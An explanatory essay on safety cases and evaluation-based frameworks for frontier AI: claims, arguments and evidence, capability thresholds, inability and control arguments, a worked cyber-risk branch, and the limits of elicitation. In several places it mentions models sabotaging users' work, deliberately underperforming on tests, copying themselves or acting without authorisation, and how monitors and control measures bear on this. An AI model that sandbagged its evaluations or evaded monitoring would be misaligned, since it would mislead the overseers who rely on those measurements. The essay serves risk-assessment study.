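# Safety cases for frontier AI and the choice between evaluation-based safety frameworks

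## Two ways to decide whether a model is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and military equipment. In the past few years, researchers, governments and AI companies have been studying whether safety cases could also support decisions about frontier AI. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

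The companies that build these models have mostly used a different method. They test a model for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and add protections once the model reaches a level they set beforehand. A company policy of this kind is a threshold framework. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

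Both approaches are used to decide whether to keep training a model, whether to let staff use it, and whether to sell access to it. Both rely on measurements of what the model can do, but they treat doubtful measurements very differently. By 2026, the leading developers were getting doubtful measurements on some of their most important tests.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose a landlord wants to let her tenants hold a party for twenty people on a third-floor balcony. She claims that the balcony will carry them. Her argument is that twenty people weigh about a tonne and a half, that the engineer designed the slab to carry three tonnes, and that nothing has weakened it since. Her evidence is the engineer's load calculation and a surveyor's report from last spring. She needs the argument to connect the load calculation to the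 party, and the surveyor's report to support her assumption that rust hasn't weakened the slab. The safety case covers only twenty people on that balcony, so she would need a new one if forty people came and started dancing.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, treat those limits as a fourth part, the scope, and call the top claim the objective. On their account, a safety case differs from other safety paperwork because it is an argument about outcomes. Test results alone do not qualify, and neither does a list of good practices the developer followed. "We tested the model with the best methods available" describes a process, and the developer still has to set out the steps from there to "the model does not pose an unacceptable risk". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define the safety case in nearly the same terms and add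 that the argument must be defensible, which presupposes that someone will challenge it.

The practice developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where safety had meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow the rules without ever properly assessing whether its own plant was safe. Safety cases made the developer responsible for that assessment. They later spread to defence, aerospace and self-driving cars, although some safety engineers think they can create false confidence.

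### The vocabulary of thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. A model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it, and a user who finds the right wording may get the code. Evaluators therefore try to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra training and computing power, a process called elicitation. They cannot test the most dangerous activities directly, for example by having volunteers make a pathogen, so they use proxy tasks instead.

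A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes the capability less likely to lead to harm. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs called classifiers that screen questions and answers, and limit who gets access. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model privately and undo its training to refuse.

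A baseline is a measurement with which the developer compares a model's score. It may be the performance of human experts, a control group that works without the model, or an earlier model. Many thresholds include a baseline in their wording. For example, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk describes a model that gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Without the reference to 2021, nobody could say how much help is "meaningful". A model's uplift is the difference between what people achieve with it and without it.

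### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls the building block of a threshold framework an if-then commitment. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he explains that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary to put them in place.

In Karnofsky's worked example, the "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer may release a model with this capability only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky adds that in practice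 this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

Much of the appeal of such a commitment is political. People who disagree about whether the danger is close can still agree to it, because a developer has to do little beyond testing unless its models develop the dangerous capability.

Worked up into a company policy, the procedure runs roughly like this:

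1. The developer describes its threat models, plausible routes from an AI model to a catastrophe, and derives capability thresholds from them.
2. It chooses tests and fixes the scores that will count as a warning.
3. It runs the tests, typically before release, and often during training and after release as well.
4. It compares the scores with the warning levels and, where it has doubts, brings in experts or further tests.
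5. It applies the safeguards that the policy lists for the threshold in question, or holds the model back until it can.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, surveys them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By its latest count, in December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Twenty have promised one since the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of the twelve published policies use capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not.

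| Element of the policy | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

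The last row matters because every step after the test depends on the score. Only seven companies say they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate the model. The survey describes Anthropic's policy before its February 2026 rewrite.

Lawmakers have since set some of the requirements for these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

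### Arguing down from the harm

A safety case starts instead with the harm to be avoided. Buhl and colleagues sketch what an early one might look like for a system that anyone with a free account can use. The top claim is that the chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The developer breaks this into smaller claims until each is small enough to check. The next claim down is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This is an inability argument, one of several types of safety argument and the easiest to make for a weak model. The developer splits it into separate claims that the system has not crossed particular red lines, which are the dangerous capabilities that matter.

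Then the developer attaches the evidence. Buhl and colleagues list a report on how the developer identified the risks, a record of which experts helped set the red lines and how, the evaluation results and the script that produced them, and a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points). They also list a forecast of how much the system might improve after release as users find better prompts and tools. The forecast affects the scope of the case, because the sketch includes a margin for a year of such improvements and some further training. Once the system exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

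The developer writes the safety case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and then it goes to a decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator. They all assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sound even for near-term systems. One likely reason for their caution is that it takes a lot of argument to get from a test score to a risk figure like one in ten million.

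### One doubtful result, two procedures

A hypothetical company has to decide whether to sell access to a model called Kestrel. The company worries that Kestrel could coach a novice through making a known pathogen. As a proxy, its biologists write 240 questions about rescuing failed laboratory procedures and give them to a panel of working virologists. The virologists average 70 per cent, so the company makes that its warning level. Kestrel scores 66 per cent. With 240 questions, the statistical margin is about six points either way, so Kestrel's true score on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 72 per cent. The testers say they had one week and might have got better performance from the model with more time to work on prompts and tools.

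Under a threshold framework, taken literally, Kestrel's score below 70 means the company owes no extra safeguards and can sell access with its ordinary protections. The burden of proof is on whoever says the model is dangerous, so an employee who thinks this is a mistake has to show that Kestrel has the dangerous capability.

A company can reverse that burden by adopting a rule for doubtful results, and OpenAI has something close to one. It treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were. By that standard, Kestrel counts as over the threshold. The company would have to install the listed safeguards, such as a classifier for biology questions and tighter security around the weights, and could then go ahead.

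In a safety case, the company's main claim is that selling access to Kestrel for the next twelve months, with ordinary protections, will not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack above a stated limit. Four sub-claims support it: that Kestrel cannot give a novice meaningful help, that the 240 questions cover the steps at which novices fail, that the testers elicited something near the model's full ability, and that no likely improvement within the year would change these conclusions. A competent reviewer will quickly see that the first and third are weak. A range of scores that includes the virologists' average cannot support the first, and one week of elicitation does little to support the third. The case therefore fails, and the company does not sell access, because it may not do so without a successful case.

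At this point the company has not shown that Kestrel is safe, though nobody has found it dangerous. The company can continue in several ways. It can collect better evidence, for instance by running a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without the model. It can narrow the scope and offer Kestrel only to vetted hospitals and universities. It can also drop the sub-claim about inability and argue that the safeguards would hold even if Kestrel is capable, which requires quite different evidence.

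The two procedures also use different evidence. In a strict threshold framework, tests chosen in advance determine the decision. This is a strength, since the company set the warning level at 70 before it knew that Kestrel would score 66. A safety case can use any evidence that bears on its top claim, such as misuse reports from the previous model, the difficulty of buying the starting materials, and the opinion of outside experts. The company has to explain why each item matters and why they are sufficient together. This lets a careful author describe the risk much more fully, but it also gives an author who wants a favorable conclusion more room to play down a bad score.

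In practice, the two approaches overlap. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that a decision about a threshold also reflects a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including red-teaming by experts and the quality of the tests themselves. A threshold framework with a "cannot rule out" rule also resembles a safety case at first, because a doubtful score stops the launch under both. After that, a company following a fixed list of safeguards only has to install them, while a company with a safety case must also show that its safeguards bring the risk below the limit.

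In August 2026, OpenAI faced a real case like Kestrel's and restricted work on a model before it knew whether the model had the capabilities it was worried about. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that internal tests and expert assessments of Astra, then an unreleased model, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on them, with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and continued testing, but paused all work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government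 agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model before release.

Anthropic had met the same difficulty six months earlier, with a threshold for automating AI research, but responded differently. Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore supplemented the threshold test with an argument, publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work. Its policy would have required some form of this report only if the model had crossed the threshold.

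### The argument inside a threshold framework

A threshold framework already contains an implicit argument that models below its thresholds are safe enough to release, and that models above them are safe enough once the listed safeguards are in place. A developer can follow its framework perfectly and still be wrong about the risk, because a threshold may be too high, the safeguards may be too weak for the capability they address, or harm may come by a route for which the company has no threshold.

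For this reason, Buhl and colleagues do not accept "we followed our framework" as a safety case. The developer would also have to justify the framework, explaining why it set the thresholds where it did and why a model below them poses no unacceptable risk. Their own sketch of a safety case also uses capability thresholds, which it calls red lines, and turns each one into a sub-claim. They see safety cases as a complement to frameworks. A framework is a policy for all of a company's models, and a safety case applies that policy, with reasons, to one system in one setting.

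They also see a use for safety cases where nobody yet knows which safeguards to prescribe. A company that writes "classifiers of type A and security level B" into its policy for a model two years away is guessing. It can instead commit to an outcome, that its safeguards will be sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, and prove this later with a safety case. But "sufficient" then means whatever the reviewer will accept, so the quality of the reviewer matters much more than it does under a fixed list of safeguards.

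### The frameworks at the end of 2026

Of the three best-known developers, Google DeepMind has the plainest threshold framework. METR's survey quotes Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which the company may have revised since. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by tracing the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and working out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for each. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One level describes a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff draw up a response plan for approval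 by a governance body such as the company's AGI Safety Council, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong.

Anthropic has moved furthest from this pattern. Its first policy, in 2023, tied levels of capability to required protections known as AI Safety Levels. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, describes that design. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, arguing that one company acting alone cannot keep the risk from the whole industry low.

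Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps capability thresholds but changes what hangs on them. There are four:

- help for people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon
- a substitute for the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a new one
- AI systems so trusted and well placed that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results
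- the automation, or dramatic acceleration, of research in key fields, above all AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The recommendations hardly mention particular tests. Under them, a developer "should make a strong argument" that a given harm will not follow. Anthropic leaves the means largely open because it thinks it is too early to specify the evaluations or safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, identifies flexibility as the fundamental design principle in his *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

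Anthropic sets out its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it does not consider hard commitments but promises to grade itself against. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways past its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It aimed to do this by 1 January 2027 and marked the goal as completed on 6 October 2026.

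A Risk Report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains the company's decisions to proceed. Its structure is close to that of a safety case. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third, that severe and pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, rests on four sub-claims, including ones about experience with earlier models and the results of the alignment assessment. But the top-level question differs from that of a classic safety case. Anthropic undertakes to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a model could pass that test while posing a risk that a nuclear regulator would never accept.

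None of this obliges Anthropic to stop at a given score, but the company said explicitly in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It did so on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

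OpenAI falls between the two approaches, with a written framework based on thresholds and safety cases developing around it. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains the two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model at Critical could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards during development too. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

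The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies parts of this to legal duties in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation. OpenAI now also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, which amounts to an argument with a scope. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). No replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November.

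OpenAI has adopted safety cases by name, for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed review. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then examine the case, and each can veto the run. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes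 the company had introduced. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from sealed-off research to use by staff, and another before public release.

On the day that Anthropic's pause became public, OpenAI proposed a combination of the two procedures for the whole industry. The second of the two principles in its *People must remain in control of the future* would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold. A developer would therefore have to make its case at each threshold, and that case would determine whether it could continue. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. For the first threshold, it would focus the demonstration on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's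 reasoning and actions.

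## From a threat to the claim that a model is not capable of it

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument a developer can make that a model will not cause a catastrophe, and explains them with the example of a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe wherever its owner leaves it. In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail, just as a capable model may be unable to do harm while its developer monitors it or keeps it off the internet. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free and able to steal the diamond but reliably doesn't. In a deference argument, the owner relies on the boss of a security firm, who says the diamond is safe. For AI, the boss is another AI system whose judgement people have good reason to trust.

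Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the arguments in roughly this order as models become more powerful. Most developers began with inability, which depends more on capability measurement than the other arguments do. A developer who makes an inability argument claims that the model would be harmless in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. They need no evidence about their filters, their customers or the model's intentions. But they have to show that an ability is absent, which is much harder than showing that it is present. One successful break-in proves that a model can break into a computer, but a hundred failures under test conditions don't prove that it can't, so the developer must also argue that it would fail in other realistic settings.

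### A cyber case, claim by claim

The most detailed published example concerns hacking. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose this subject for *Safety case template for frontier AI* because researchers already understand fairly well how cyberattacks happen.

Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds of step to get from the top claim down to a test result. In a decomposition, the developer splits a claim into parts, for example by dividing cyber risk into types of attack. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim they cannot check with a similar one they can, such as a claim about test tasks instead of real attacks. Each step needs a side-claim to justify it, either that the parts make up the whole or that the substitute is close enough to the original. Goemans and colleagues also write down defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

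The top-level claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk if deployed. The developer argues this separately for each domain, such as cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of control. Within the cyber case, the developer separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Nobody can test a model on a form of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this part of the argument. Harm could spread faster than monitoring detects it, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

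For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each name an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. Their worked example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has the same budget but one to three years of professional experience. In this template, a model provides uplift if it raises an attacker to the level of a higher tier. The developer has to cover at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones.

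A developer can't let the model attack a real power station, so she uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player has to get past a computer system's defences to find a hidden string of text. Goemans and colleagues propose one set of tasks for discovering security flaws and another for exploiting them. The developer can run these with an automated agent, with an agent that a person supervises and helps, or with volunteers who chat with the model. She needs more than one setting because a user with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the user could by chatting with the model.

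One full branch, from the top claim to a test result, runs as follows:

- The system poses no unacceptable risk if deployed.
  - It poses no unacceptable cyber risk. *Side-claim: the developer has identified every major risk domain, and the separate risks are still acceptable when added together.*
    - It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional cyberattacks. *Side-claim: every attack is either conventional or novel.*
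      - It cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher tier in discovering and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water supply. *Side-claim: the developer has chosen the right risk models.*
        - It cannot do so on a set of flaw-discovery tasks. *Side-claim: the tasks predict real-world ability, and the threshold score separates one tier of attacker from the next.*
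          - It cannot do so as an agent with a human supervisor. *Side-claim: the chosen test settings cover the ways in which this attacker might use the system.*
            - In that setting, it scored no higher than the apprentice baseline. *Evidence: the results and an independent review of them. Side-claim: the testers brought out as much of the system's ability as the risk model requires.*

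Most of the uncertainty in a branch like this sits in four places.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| From the top claim to the risk models | The risk models cover the serious routes to harm |
| From a risk model to a proxy task | The proxy task is no harder than the real activity |
| From the proxy task to a test setting | The model gets at least what an attacker could give it |
| From today's result to the whole period of use | The result leaves a margin until the next test |

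### The same branch with numbers

Suppose the company behind Kestrel, the hypothetical model that scored just below a panel of virologists, also has to deal with cyber risk. It assembles 100 flaw-discovery tasks. Technical non-experts with a search engine solve 10 of them on average and apprentices solve 40, so the company sets its threshold at 40. Kestrel then attempts the tasks as an agent, with occasional hints from a tester playing the non-expert, and solves 22.

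The company plans to test again in six months. It forecasts that better prompts and tools will add at most 8 solved tasks by then, bringing Kestrel's total to at most 30, still 10 below the threshold. If all four assumptions hold, and leaving chance variation aside, the company can claim that for the next six months Kestrel will not turn a non-expert into an apprentice at finding flaws in infrastructure. It needs similar branches for exploiting flaws and for other attackers before it can claim that Kestrel poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

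### How each link can break

A criminal gang with ten years' experience uses Kestrel to write 50,000 emails to hospital staff, each mentioning a real colleague and a real meeting. The gang already knows how to break into hospital networks and needs only a few passwords. The company never wrote a risk model for experienced criminals who send personalised emails. Kestrel's score of 22 and the company's conclusion about non-experts and power stations are still correct, but the company can no longer claim that Kestrel poses no unacceptable cyber risk, only that Kestrel poses none by the routes the company tested.

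Goemans and colleagues partly foresee this gap. They define uplift as a move to a higher tier, so letting the same gang attack a hundred times as often does not count as uplift. They leave larger and more frequent attacks, and attacks by AI systems acting on their own, to future research. They also point out that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may need help from national security agencies to write a complete list. Clymer and colleagues set a more modest standard. They concede that a red team will always miss some routes, so the developer should argue that the team is about as good at finding them as the people who might misuse the model.

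The rule about testing the easiest attacks first ranks attacks by how hard they are for people, but different attacks may be hard for a model. A model could get stuck on a badly designed login page and still detect a subtle flaw in a million lines of code that a specialist would need weeks to find. A developer who relies on the rule should also check that the model fails at harder tasks.

The proxy task can misrepresent the real threat even when the company has chosen the right route. The company wrote its 100 tasks from scratch so that Kestrel could not have seen the answers in training, and gave them unusual, carefully hidden flaws. A real waterworks may run ten-year-old software that nobody has updated, with flaws that anyone can look up online. Kestrel might fail 78 of the company's tasks and still find a way into most waterworks. The tasks would then be harder than a real attack, so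 Kestrel's score would give the company no basis for a claim about infrastructure, and the whole branch of the argument would be unsupported.

An easier proxy task prevents this mistake. For example, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, as a proxy for surviving and making money on the internet by itself. A model that cannot open the account is very unlikely to manage the rest. But a model could soon learn to open accounts, and its developer could then no longer argue that the model is incapable, even though it was still harmless. This gives developers a reason to pick harder tasks, and Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may push evaluators towards tasks on which the model does badly.

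A single total can also hide a dangerous strength in one area. Suppose the 22 tasks that Kestrel solved were exactly the tasks in the set that involved one type of industrial controller. Kestrel would have a perfect score on that controller, and an attacker could look for sites that use it.

The test setting is a problem if the company gives the model fewer resources than an attacker would. In the template, the non-expert can spend up to $1,000 on an operation. Suppose the company gives Kestrel $5 of computing and one attempt per task. A second team gives it $100 and twenty attempts per task, and Kestrel solves 44 tasks. This result is evidence that the company's claim is false, whereas a missing risk model or a badly chosen task would only leave the claim unsupported. The claims above it fail too, unless the company can show that its safeguards would stop the attacker.

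How much effort testers should put into eliciting a model's capabilities depends on which attacker they are worried about. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for a non-expert. For a nation state, they want testers to use the best methods available, but admit that even these may fall short, since a government might train the model on a private database of security flaws.

Finally, the margin may run out even if the company tested Kestrel properly. Two months after release, an unrelated software firm publishes a free program that helps AI agents plan long tasks. With it, Kestrel solves 42. The company's claim was true at release but is now false, and the next test is not planned for another four months.

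The consequences depend heavily on how the company released the model. If customers reach Kestrel through the company's own servers, it can rerun the tests, restrict access or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, it can do none of this for copies already in circulation, so its original case would have needed a margin large enough for every improvement that anyone might make. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task, to see how difficult a version the model can complete. They think GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they find it hard to rule out that better tools will later make a model dangerous, so a developer needs a large margin to make the argument safely.

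Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses an early warning for a similar purpose. A red line marks an intolerable level of risk, and a yellow line comes before it. With a yellow line at 30 tasks, Kestrel's developer could start work on safeguards while the model was still 10 tasks short of the threshold. But it would have to keep testing between releases, or it would learn of both crossings at the same time.

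### Red lines and a figure for the risk

The inability argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched covers more dangerous capabilities in less detail, with a red line for each. The difficult part is justifying the choice of capabilities and the position of each line. Goemans and colleagues face the same problem within cyber risk when they choose risk models and decide which score separates a non-expert from an apprentice.

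The main disagreement is over the top claim. Buhl and colleagues set a numerical limit, a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a thousand or more deaths. Goemans and colleagues claim only that there is no "unacceptable" risk, because they think a numerical limit would make the argument look more rigorous than the evidence allows.

A short calculation supports them. Suppose 500 non-experts a year use Kestrel to attack infrastructure. For the yearly risk of an attack killing a thousand people to stay below one in ten million, each attempt must have less than about a one in five billion chance of doing so. A test with 100 tasks cannot distinguish a chance that small from one in a million. The company would need separate estimates of how many people try, how often they succeed, and how often a successful attack kills that many people. But a reviewer can check a figure against its assumptions,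 whereas two reviewers can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a risk is "unacceptable". Goemans and colleagues accept this drawback of qualitative terms for now, and Buhl and colleagues also expect early safety cases to use qualitative aims.

Buhl and colleagues make the margin for later improvements a condition of the safety case, which expires once improvements exceed it. For further training, they mention a margin of 10 per cent of the computing power used in pre-training. Goemans and colleagues rely more on cautious thresholds, monitoring and a written procedure for revising the case. An expiry condition is easier to enforce, but only if someone measures how much users have improved the system since its release.

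### How far the argument still reaches

An inability argument can fail before anyone demonstrates the capability. By late 2026, OpenAI could no longer make one about the cyber capabilities of its strongest released model. On 7 August, the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra did. In the 25 days between, OpenAI had not found that Astra was dangerous at that level, but it could not soundly claim that the model wasn't.

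A series of successful attacks settled the question. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control.

Capture-the-flag tasks, which Goemans and colleagues had proposed as proxies, were no longer useful for a model this strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company retired its own set because it had become saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to distinguish between them. OpenAI replaced it with harder tests, including ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the model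 had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI had deployed its first model at the High level in cyber, one step below Critical, only in February, so the move from High to Critical took about seven months. Astra's results don't invalidate the safety case for an older model, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't expect to rely on the argument for long once its models approach a threshold.

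In biology, OpenAI still makes an inability argument, but only about the Critical level. It treats Astra as High, the level at which a model could help a novice create a known biological threat, after the model passed the warning score on three of four tests. It says that further laboratory studies might change this classification. Astra would reach Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI ran four proxy tests and concluded from the scores that Astra has not reached that level. Where it tested both Astra and a version trained to answer without refusing, the table gives the better score.

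| What the model had to predict | Best score | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus shell will package successfully | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How single mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells with different mammalian receptors | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

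The scores are all on the safe side, but the inference from them to the claim is weaker. All four tests concern biological design, and none has the model carry out a complete engineering process, so they cover one route to the Critical level much better than the other. OpenAI argues that the protein task is narrower than designing something new, and that a low score may therefore indicate limited ability. This is reasonable if the task is also easier. But an expert with a laboratory could make and test many variants, and might get useful help from predictions too rough to pass the test. OpenAI acknowledges that the warning levels were difficult to set. For the three newest tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for the last of these it also used a baseline from experimental data.

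SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, asked a version of Astra without refusal training to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers. Astra reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for its predecessor. On OpenAI's virus-shell test, the two models scored almost the same. Both results may be right, since the tests measure different skills. But a developer who had run only the virus-shell test would have seen almost no progress. Since OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound, the gaps in the table may also be smaller than they look.

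OpenAI judges that Astra has not reached even the High level in AI self-improvement, the third area the company tracks. An inability claim can therefore still be enough for that part of a safety case. For weaker models, it can often be enough for more of the case, provided that the developer has tested them well and allowed for later improvements.

Researchers had expected the argument to stop working for the strongest models. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated it weak on scalability, reasoning that systems able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes the same prediction and extends it to control arguments, which also depend on limits on what a model can do.

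A safety case can still hold when one of its arguments fails. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a model is probably safe if it cannot copy itself across the internet, or if its developer has secured the weights and monitors the model well enough. A developer who can no longer claim that the model is unable to copy itself may still be able to show adequate security and monitoring. OpenAI made a similar switch when it released Astra. It accepted that the model had Critical cyber capabilities and argued that its safeguards were sufficient against both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model.

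## When a test score counts as evidence of what a model can do

An inability argument depends on a model failing tests, and a failure is weaker evidence of inability than a success is of ability. When Kestrel, the hypothetical model from the earlier examples, fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out.

A model's test score can be far below its real ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Without retraining the model, Project Naptime then gave it a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of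 them when it had several attempts. A safety case based on the 5 per cent score would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

A low score can support a safety case only after the developer rules out explanations other than a lack of ability. The testers may have given the model too little help, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. The test may have been faulty, or too short to reveal something the model can do only occasionally.

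### Weak elicitation

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can read and write during a test. A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it would have solved it with a higher limit.

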